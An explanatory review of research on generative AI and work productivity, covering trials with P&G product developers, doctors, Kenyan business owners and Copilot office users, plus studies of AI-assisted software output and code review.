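Participants rated their feelings before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose by 0.46 standard deviations more among individuals with AI than among individuals without it. Compared with that same group without AI, the extra rise was 0.27 for pairs without AI and 0.64 for pairs with it. Anxiety, frustration and distress fell by about 0.23 standard deviations more in both AI groups than among individuals without AI.

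The researchers interpret this as AI filling part of a teammate's social role. But these people had signed up to learn about AI, and those without it had to do the first task before their training began, so they may have been a little disappointed or bored. Everyone first rated their feelings after the random assignment, which would capture disappointment at the start of the task but not boredom during it. The survey also measured reactions to a few hours with a new tool, and those reactions may fade with daily use.

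### Limits of a one-day workshop

The pairs were mostly strangers who met online for one day, with little time to build trust or divide the work by experience. An established team might gain more than 0.24 standard deviations from working together, and so be harder for one person with AI to match. The experiment also covered only the start of product development. Later stages require people to coordinate for months, negotiate with suppliers and test prototypes.

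The individuals and pairs were less comparable than the groups with and without AI. The trial's registration, *Generative AI & TeamWork* (Ayoubi, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani, 2024), set targets of 30 people working alone without AI and 94 with it, but the final numbers were 154 and 155. When someone's partner didn't show up, the researchers moved that person to the matching solo group, but this explains only part of the increase. About 60% of those working alone were R&D specialists, compared with half of those in pairs, and the people working alone had been at P&G about two years longer. After the researchers adjusted for experience, rank, gender and earlier AI use, the gains were 0.31 for pairs without AI, 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.46 for pairs with AI, so one person with AI still matched a pair without it.

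Two graders' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of only about 0.20, compared with 0.44 in Noy and Zhang's experiment. This noise makes the gains look smaller in standard deviations than they would with perfect grading. A more serious problem is that the graders did not work at P&G. Under the registered plan, people trained by business unit leaders would have done the first round of grading, and they might have known better which ideas the company had already tried.

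The researchers did not follow any proposal to market, so nobody knows how the products would have sold. As an illustration, the published version suggests that a slightly better chance of a major new product could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company of P&G's size.

Evidence from real product launches supports the idea that AI helps individuals compete, but less so at the very top. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new digital products. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches since ChatGPT's release. But teams made up a growing share of the highest-ranked products, and many solo founders never updated their product after launching it. The study compared periods and did not assign AI at random,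 so other changes may have contributed. Teams may also rank higher because they have more friends to vote for them.

*AI and jobs* describes another experiment in which individuals who worked alone with AI and spent too little time checking its output scored 38% to 44% lower than human teams. The teams took part in a separate experiment, and the individuals were not assigned to check too little, so the figure does not show how much checking would have helped. At P&G, the average person with AI did well, but the experiment didn't test how much their own checking contributed.

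Four of the study's eleven authors worked at P&G, the company gave money to the Harvard institute that coordinated the research, and Karim Lakhani, the senior Harvard author, was a paid P&G consultant in 2021 and 2022. P&G managers also helped design the workshop and approved the grading method. According to One Useful Thing, the company had no control over the results or the data. The researchers registered the trial publicly and had graders score the proposals blind, which limits how much anyone's hopes could have affected the main comparison.

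## Doctors and Kenyan business owners: two trials with no average gain

Consultants, law students and product developers all did at least some of their work better with GPT-4, but average results did not clearly improve in two other randomized experiments. American doctors with GPT-4 reasoned about difficult cases little better than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. Small business owners in Kenya who got advice from GPT-4 earned about as much on average as those who did not, but weaker businesses earned less with the advice and stronger ones probably earned more.

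### Fifty doctors and six difficult cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial of 50 doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine. Twenty-six were fully qualified and 24 were residents, still training in their specialty. A randomly chosen half got a ChatGPT Plus account running GPT-4, with no training in using it. Everyone could consult their normal sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, but the control group could not use AI chatbots.

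Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases and was told to put quality ahead of finishing them all. The cases described real patients' symptoms, examinations and test results, and came from a set that researchers used in the 1990s to test early diagnostic software. The set has never been public, so the answers can't have been in GPT-4's training data. Goh and colleagues also replaced technical terms that would reveal the disease with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash".

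Earlier tests of AI in medicine mostly counted correct diagnoses, but these researchers wanted to grade the reasoning too. For each case, doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as a further test. Two graders scored every grid without knowing who had used GPT-4.

The published percentages are consistent with a scale of 19 points per case, two of them for the right final diagnosis. Most of the points were for a full and accurate account of the evidence, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that a doctor named the right disease 74% of the time.

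| | Doctors without GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases completed | 119 | 125 | 18 (six cases, three times) |
| Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Range of the middle half of scores | 63% to 84% | 66% to 87% | 82% to 97% |
| Median minutes per case | 9.4 | 8.7 | |

The doctors with GPT-4 scored two points higher than the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. Goh and colleagues had planned for enough doctors to probably detect a gain of 8 points. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points.

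The time result is just as uncertain. Doctors with GPT-4 spent 82 seconds less per case, about 15% of the control group's median, after adjustment for differences between cases and doctors. The confidence interval runs from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more.

Final diagnoses were somewhat better with GPT-4. The odds that a diagnosis was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. If 70 of every 100 diagnoses were at least partly right without GPT-4, about 82 would be with it. That difference would matter a great deal to patients, but the trial was too small to show whether it was real.

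### GPT-4 scored higher without the doctors

The researchers also gave the six cases to GPT-4 directly, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and mixed its answers in with the doctors' for grading. GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points above the control group, with an interval from 2 to 30. The interval is wide because GPT-4 produced only 18 answers.

Goh and colleagues warn against reading this as a case for diagnosis without doctors. A human had already questioned and examined each patient, picked out what mattered and written it up, which doctors do themselves in practice.

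Still, the half of the doctors who had GPT-4 scored about as well as those who did not. All 22 chat records that survived a technical fault show the doctor using it, so they didn't simply ignore it. Many would probably have scored higher if they had pasted in each case and copied the reply into the grid.

One explanation is that the doctors prompted badly. The researchers' prompt contained the full case and clear instructions, while a doctor might have typed a short question, as they would into a search engine. Among doctors who used ChatGPT more than once a month, the AI group scored 5 points higher than the control group. Among less frequent users, the AI group scored half a point lower. But only nine doctors in the AI group were frequent users, and the interval for their gain runs from −7 to 16.

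Doctors may also have settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. This would be the opposite of the overreliance that led consultants to recommend the wrong clothing brand. Both situations look the same to the user, who gets a fluent answer from GPT-4 and has to decide whether to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

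The grid may explain part of the gap. A doctor who notices a finding but doesn't bother to write it down loses points, whereas GPT-4 lists everything without needing extra time. If so, some of GPT-4's lead reflects more complete writing rather than better judgment. That would not explain why so little of that completeness reached the doctors' answers.

Other researchers responded by changing the tool. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a clinician on the diagnosis, so that a good result would depend less on the doctor's skill at prompting.

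### Treatment decisions: better scores, but more time

Goh and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on the decisions doctors make after a diagnosis, such as choosing a treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, they randomly assigned 92 doctors to work on five cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual sources or with their usual sources alone. Experts wrote the cases and agreed on how to score them.

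This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review. The extra time may explain part of the gain. Reading GPT-4's reply could have made doctors think longer about the patient, and some might have scored higher with two more minutes of thought and no AI.

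The two trials contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. If GPT-4 had the same effect on both kinds of task, a gap of 4.5 points between the trials would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. The trials also used different scoring, so their points are not quite equivalent. According to the review, the type of task and the information available could also explain the difference.

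### A business adviser on WhatsApp

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could help people run a business. Unlike the doctors, who had to produce a written answer, business owners have to act on one. The study followed 640 small business owners across Kenya from May to November 2023. They sold food or clothes, farmed, or ran shops offering services such as printing and internet access. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the group to about $340 near the top.

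The researchers found the owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI, so unlike the Procter & Gamble staff, the owners had not signed up to learn about it. After surveying sales and profits three times, the researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to the AI group and 318 to the control group.

Owners in the AI group could send unlimited messages to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. Its instructions were to act as a mentor to Kenyan owners with little money, avoid costly or high-tech ideas, and answer each question with three to five suggestions. Owners could type a number to hear more about a suggestion. A short introduction warned them that the advice might be wrong and urged them to think carefully about which advice to use.

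The control group got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The guides worked as a placebo, since only one owner mentioned them when describing changes to their business.

Otis and colleagues surveyed everyone four more times over two months, asking about sales and profits in the past week and the past month. Ninety-seven percent completed every survey, so attrition is a much smaller problem here than in the BCG coding experiment. The owners reported the figures themselves, and those with a free adviser might have exaggerated their success to please the researchers. That would make the AI look better than it was, so it can't explain the losses.

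### Both groups grew

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, appeared in *Management Science*. Its appendix gives average sales and profits before and after the AI group got the assistant, with the most extreme values capped:

| Kenyan shillings | AI group, before → after | Control group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales | 41,134 → 54,832 (+33%) | 40,781 → 51,392 (+26%) |
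| Monthly profit | 19,010 → 25,987 (+37%) | 20,097 → 25,699 (+28%) |
| Weekly sales | 12,641 → 15,702 (+24%) | 13,085 → 15,965 (+22%) |
| Weekly profit | 4,831 → 6,953 (+44%) | 5,339 → 6,976 (+31%) |

Monthly profit rose by 37% in the AI group and by 28% in the control group over the same months, so GPT-4 can't be credited with the whole 37%. The AI group grew slightly faster on all four measures, but earnings differed so much between owners that chance could easily have produced the gap. The researchers combined the four measures into one index and found no significant average effect.

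The effect was not necessarily zero. In the 2024 version, the estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues translated the estimate into a rise of about 3% to 4% in sales and profits. The top of the interval would then be a rise of 10% to 14%, which is as large as the gains from in-person business training. Such training costs hundreds of dollars per person and the assistant cost a few dollars, so even a 4% gain would have been a bargain, but the trial was too small to detect one.

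Some owners in the control group probably also used AI, which could have narrowed the difference between the groups. Before the experiment, 38% of them reported using ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers' article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2026), says that 80% of participants had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool, but the survey data in the appendix contradict this.

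### Strong businesses gained and weak ones lost

The researchers decided in advance to compare owners whose sales and profits were above the median before the experiment with those below it. They split the control group the same way, so regression to the mean can't explain the result. The BCG product-development experiment lacked this check.

| | Effect of the AI assistant | Probability of such an effect by chance | Same, allowing for several tests |
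|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | No clear effect | 32% | 32% |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | Under 1% | 2% |
| Stronger half | Over 15% better | 7% | 9% |
| Difference between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 1% | 2% |

The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, even though the gain is larger. A few very successful businesses make the average gain for the stronger half hard to estimate precisely, so the journal abstract says that strong owners "may have benefited". The article for managers reports the 15% gain as fact. There is good evidence that the effect differed between the two halves.

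The result depends somewhat on how the researchers measured success. Their plan listed four versions of the index, two of which used a transformation similar to a logarithm, which focuses on percentage changes. Otis and colleagues report that the results were weakest with that transformation. They prefer plain shilling amounts because the transformation gives too much weight to owners who reported earning nothing. That is reasonable, but plain amounts give more weight to the largest businesses.

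A "high performer" here had a larger income from the business but was not necessarily a more skilled manager. An owner with a good location or some savings could have been in the upper half without being better at judging advice.

### Did the weaker owners ask about harder problems?

The researchers changed their minds about why the assistant hurt weaker owners. In their February 2024 draft, they argued that these owners sought help with harder problems. One owner described a shop close to bankruptcy because demand had collapsed, while another, whose cereal shop was thriving, asked how to expand. The researchers measured difficulty by using a language tool to score how closely each question resembled one about a business in serious trouble.

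The evidence for this explanation was thin. Weaker owners' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on this measure, but a gap that large would arise by chance 10% of the time. Counting every message separately lowered that to 4%. The published version dropped the explanation and reports that the different effects do not appear to come from the questions or the advice.

Later analysis supports the change. Stronger and weaker owners asked about similar topics, and a computer model used to predict which half an owner belonged to from their messages did no better than guessing. Weaker owners sent a median of nine messages and stronger owners eight, and both groups received a median of 15 suggestions.

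Harder problems alone also wouldn't explain a loss, because weak owners in the control group presumably faced the same collapsing demand and aggressive competitors. If GPT-4 couldn't help with a problem, the owner should have done as well as the control group, not 10% worse. To do worse, owners must have done something harmful or costly because of the advice.

### Similar advice, different choices

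The published version attributes the difference to which suggestions owners carried out. After the experiment began, owners described in their own words what they had changed. Among weaker owners, about 53% of the AI group mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of the control group. Among stronger owners, the AI made no significant difference to the share who mentioned them.

A discount can hurt a business. For example, a hypothetical milk seller buys a liter for 50 shillings, sells it for 60 and sells 100 liters a day, for a daily profit of 1,000 shillings. A 10% discount lowers the price to 54 shillings and the profit per liter from 10 shillings to 4, so the seller has to sell 250 liters a day to earn the same amount. Advertising carries a similar risk, because the owner pays for it whether or not customers come.

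Stronger owners were more likely to describe changes that fitted their own business. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, another found alternative power during blackouts, and a car-wash owner began selling a new detergent. About 11% of stronger owners in the AI group mentioned the assistant unprompted when describing their changes, compared with 2% to 3% of weaker owners.

This explanation is plausible, but I think the data support it only loosely. In the control group, stronger owners mentioned discounts and advertising more often than weaker ones (55% versus 41%). With the assistant, the weaker owners caught up with the habits of successful businesses. Discounts may still have hurt them if they had thinner margins or chose the wrong products, but nobody measured that.

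The count also relies on keywords. Otis and colleagues looked for words beginning with "reduc", for example, so an owner who wrote about reducing debts would count as giving discounts. They acknowledge that the method is imprecise. More importantly, they didn't randomly assign owners to follow particular suggestions, and they looked for this explanation only after seeing the results. They found no consistent effects on the seven possible mechanisms they had planned to test, such as better management practices and time management.

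### Why the equalizing effect reversed

Weak writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment could hand in ChatGPT's text, but a business owner who gets advice has to choose among the suggestions, adapt one, pay for it and carry it out. Owners who are bad at those steps stay bad at them, even with more suggestions to choose from.

In the earlier experiments, the researchers chose the task, and GPT-4's answer was mostly good, as on the shoe task, or mostly bad, as in the Kleding case. The Kenyan owners could ask about anything and got a mix of good and bad ideas, so their results depended more on their judgment.

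Having an AI make the decisions would not necessarily have solved this. According to the article for managers, when Anthropic let an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small vending business in its office, the model soon lost money, selling goods at a loss and giving some away. GPT-4 did do better alone than with a doctor in the diagnostic cases, but those cases came with all the relevant facts, while the Kenyan assistant had only what an owner typed into WhatsApp.

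Differences in money could explain the reversal as well as differences in judgment could. An owner with savings can buy stock for a new product line and survive if it fails, while a poorer owner may have to cut back elsewhere to buy the same stock. Since the researchers grouped owners by sales and profits, they can't separate these explanations. They say they don't know whether they could have helped the weaker owners choose better or whether the losses reflect deeper differences in ability.

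Two months is also a short time to judge a business decision. A discount lowers income right away, but the customers it attracts may become regulars only later. The stronger owners' gains could fade as well, especially if competitors start getting the same advice.

The researchers suggest giving these assistants more information about each business, such as its accounts and competitors, so they can filter out generic advice. That would probably help an owner who can't tell which suggestion fits, and do much less for one who recognizes a good idea but can't afford to try it.

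## Office staff and whole firms: how much of the gain survives in daily work

Most of the experiments so far gave people a few tasks and measured the results within hours. Employers want to know how an AI assistant affects work over months, when staff also sit in meetings, wait for colleagues and choose whether to use it. The largest randomized trial on this question tested a Microsoft office assistant, which saved the average worker a little over an hour a week on email.

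### Copilot in 66 large firms

Microsoft 365 Copilot put GPT-4 models inside the programs that office staff already used. It could summarize email threads and draft replies in Outlook, take notes on video meetings in Teams, and write text in Word. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at 66 firms that ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm recruited staff who relied heavily on these programs. About half of the 7,137 workers, chosen at random, got a Copilot license for six months. The rest could still use other AI tools such as ChatGPT, and a few got Copilot anyway.

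The researchers used Microsoft's logs of when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents. The logs covered several months before the trial, so the researchers could compare each person's change with the change among colleagues without a license. They couldn't see the content of anyone's work, so the trial measured how people spent their time but not the quality of their work. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, and its marketing staff recruited the firms.

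More than 90% of people with a license tried Copilot, but the average person used it in only 41% of weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% at the start and settled at about 37% in the last two months. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks in one firm to 75% in another. A person's firm predicted their use more than twice as well as their own earlier work habits did. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain the differences between firms, but they had no data on either.

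| Hours per week | Average before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Writing and editing in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

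Offering workers Copilot cut their time on email by 11%, or about 3% of a 40-hour week. They replied to as many email threads as before, so they did roughly the same amount of email work in less time.

The widely quoted figure of 3.6 hours, a cut of 31%, applies to people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had been offered it. As in the company trials of GitHub Copilot, the researchers divided the average saving, here 1.3 hours, by the difference in use. The two figures imply that the offer turned about 36 in every 100 workers into regular users. This calculation attributes the whole saving to regular users. If another 40 in every 100 used Copilot now and then and saved half an hour each, they would account for 0.2 hours of the average, and the saving for regular users would drop to about three hours. The 1.3-hour average doesn't depend on any such assumption.

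The way the logs count email time may also inflate the saving. An email session ends only when someone has opened no new message for 15 minutes, so a person who glances at one email every ten minutes all morning records a whole morning of email. If Copilot's summaries let that person read everything in one go, the recorded time falls by hours, although the time spent reading may hardly change. The extra blocks of time without email suggest that people were interrupted less, which is still a benefit. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, estimated the saving on reading email at only half an hour a week.

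The results for documents were weaker, partly because only 2,525 of the participants used Word regularly. Documents that several people worked on took an average of 12 days to finish. Regular Copilot users finished them about three days (25%) sooner, and people offered Copilot finished them about 14% sooner on average. Documents written by one person took as long as before, and people did not complete significantly more documents. These times are in calendar days, which include nights and waiting for colleagues, so they aren't comparable with the 40% reduction in minutes that Noy and Zhang measured on short writing tasks.

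### Why meetings stayed the same

People used Copilot most often in Teams, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. The kinds of meetings they attended also hardly changed. This is evidence against the possibility that AI notes made meetings more useful and people filled the time saved by moving other work into them, such as brainstorming.

Dillon and colleagues think meetings changed little mainly because shortening one takes the agreement of everyone in it, whereas a worker can decide alone how to deal with an inbox. Firms could buy at most 300 licenses at the time, and the typical participant had only about one close colleague with Copilot. The share of meetings that people joined late or left early, which they could do by themselves, rose by half a percentage point, from 31%. People also attended about 5% more recurring meetings, though they did not spend significantly more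 time in them. In the first month they went to more large meetings, which may have been training sessions on Copilot.

The researchers tested this idea by comparing people who had more colleagues with Copilot to people who had fewer, and found no significant differences. Even in the teams with more licenses, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had one. A firm that gave Copilot to everyone and redesigned its meetings might see a larger effect that this trial could not detect.

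### What workers say they save

Surveys cover more jobs and more kinds of AI than any single trial, but they rely on workers' own estimates. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accountants, software developers, lawyers, teachers and office clerks. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

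American users gave a higher figure. In a national survey in November 2024, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Most workers did not use it, so the saving across all workers was about 1.4%.

Workplaces varied widely around the Danish average. Humlum and Vestergaard's revised paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), gives details from the late-2024 survey. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own version and offered training, 93% of workers had used one at work, 28% used one every day and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Where employers did none of these things, 41% had used one and 7% used one every day. Employers weren't randomly assigned to these policies, so some of the gap may reflect the kinds of firms that encourage AI.

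None of the surveys checked how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's programmers believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down, so a reported saving of 3% or 5% could easily be wrong. The Copilot trial used logs and a randomized comparison to measure a saving of similar size, but that saving covers only email.

### From a faster task to a shorter week

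A saving of 3% of the week can be consistent with experiments in which people worked 25% or 40% faster, because AI speeds up only part of the week.

Suppose AI cuts the time for certain tasks by a fifth, and those tasks fill a quarter of a 40-hour week. They then take eight hours instead of ten, which saves 5% of the week. If the worker spends the two saved hours on the same mix of work, output rises by 5.3%. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, it could not save more than a quarter of the week.

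The 5% also holds only if the worker uses AI every week and its output needs no extra checking. Someone who uses it in 41% of weeks, like the average person with a Copilot license, saves 0.8 hours a week on average, or 2%. If checking the AI's work takes half an hour in each week of use, the average saving drops to 0.6 hours, or 1.5%.

Single-task experiments measure only the first number in this chain, the 20% of time that AI saves on a suitable task. Researchers often choose tasks that suit AI, as they did with the BCG shoe task, but rarely measure how much of a normal week consists of such tasks. A 40% saving on writing that takes three hours of a 40-hour week also comes to 3% of the week, so the Danish figure is compatible with Noy and Zhang's result.

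### Where the saved time went in Denmark

Workers usually spend the time they save on more work. In the 2024 survey, 85% of Danish chatbot users said they moved some of the time saved to other tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% took longer breaks or had more leisure.

Some of that time went into work that chatbots had created. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Checking AI output and keeping its use within ethical and legal rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting the tools into the workplace made up 26%. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work, mostly from watching for and dealing with their students' use of AI. A trial that compares minutes on a task with and without AI would not measure this extra work.

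Humlum and Vestergaard could also check pay and hours, because Statistics Denmark linked the survey answers to official monthly records. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the 2024 survey, out of 115,000 invited. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2024, chatbot users' pay and hours changed by about as much as those of non-users. Users earned about 4% more than similar non-users, or 9% more if their employer encouraged chatbots, but they already earned more before ChatGPT came out.

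The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% on pay or hours. They show no effect among daily users or among those who reported saving over an hour a day. Total hours worked at firms that encouraged chatbots did not change noticeably either. In the survey, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

These results rule out a large raise but not a small one. If users saved 3% of their time and their pay rose to match, the raise should have shown up in the records. A raise half that size would have been too small to detect. Unchanged pay also doesn't show that output was unchanged, since firms may have kept the gain or passed it on to customers. The researchers couldn't test this because their financial data on firms ended in 2022. Workers also chose whether to use chatbots, so the comparison assumes that users' and non-users' pay would otherwise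 have changed similarly.

However, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, most clearly IT support. This fits the idea that AI helps newcomers most, though people who have just changed jobs may also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched occupations than for other employed Danes. The study did not compare them with switchers who didn't use chatbots, so much of that difference could come from changing jobs.

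### A company that doubled its code

Software is a good test of whether faster work leads to more output, because programmers' systems record most of the steps between writing code and releasing it. Programmers in the two largest recent studies used AI agents from 2025 and 2026, which are much stronger than GPT-4, so if the gain shrinks between those steps, a weak model is unlikely to be the reason.

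In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, conditions so favorable that the researchers treat the result as an upper bound for the industry.

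The company hit its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed little when the order went out, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew further with use.

AI probably caused only part of the doubling. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To remove company-wide trends, they used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. They estimate that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare these developers only with those who had not yet started using AI, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers argue that these methods count growth that AI caused as growth that would have happened anyway,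 so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

The researchers found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't hitting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But longer code isn't necessarily more valuable, and the researchers didn't measure what the new code accomplished.

Junior and senior engineers gained similar amounts, so AI had no equalizing effect at this company. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, had the largest percentage gains. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may partly result from high output, since people with more code to write have more use for the tools.

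The age of the code mattered more than the developer's rank. AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. This gives some support to a conjecture in *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI programming, that AI speeds up work on new code but helps little, or even does harm, in mature projects. That would explain much of the disagreement between studies. At this company the newer code also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause.

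### Somebody still has to read it

At the same company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

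Developers did not undo more of the changes they had accepted or make more later fixes. This is reassuring but weak evidence on quality, because a company that reviews its code less closely may also find fewer faults. Less careful review also means programmers learn less about what their colleagues have built, which neither measure captures.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about 20 times as much, while pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.7. The cost of AI per pull request therefore grew more than tenfold. Developers wrote code faster, but the company then ran short of time to review it. It made up the shortage partly with more human review, but mostly by moving review to AI tools.

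### Far more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from the first line of code to the finished product. They used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

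The table shows the estimated output of developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from suggestions as they type to agents that work alone. A value of 1 means no change.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
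| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The older autocomplete tools show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 36% more commits and 10% more releases. An evaluator who counted lines of code would conclude that AI had transformed programming, but the gain in releases is similar to the gains in the GPT-4 experiments.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a "weak link" model. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking, designing and deciding what to release. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* and people put in the same effort as before, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

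[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is the weight of the earlier output, so a 1% increase in that output raises the next stage by about *θ*%. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Abundant code can largely replace human effort if *σ* is above 1, but hardly can if it is near 0. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3.

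For example, if *θ* = 0.5, the next stage produces 21% more when AI doubles the amount of code and 26% more when AI multiplies it by ten. Adding even more code would barely increase the gain. Larger gains would require people to review and release code faster, or AI to take over those steps. The calculation probably exaggerates the limit somewhat because it holds human effort fixed, whereas real developers can move time from writing to reviewing.

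The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, sharply at Apple. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

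This study is not a randomized experiment either. Developers may adopt an AI tool just as they start a busy new project, which would make the tool look more effective. The researchers tried to rule this out by running the same analysis on non-AI tools. Their estimate for autocomplete is broadly in line with the 26% gain in the randomized company trials. The larger gap in the evidence is that GitHub's public projects and the app stores mostly leave out software that firms write for their own use, so a small program that saves an accounts department two days a month would not count as a gain.
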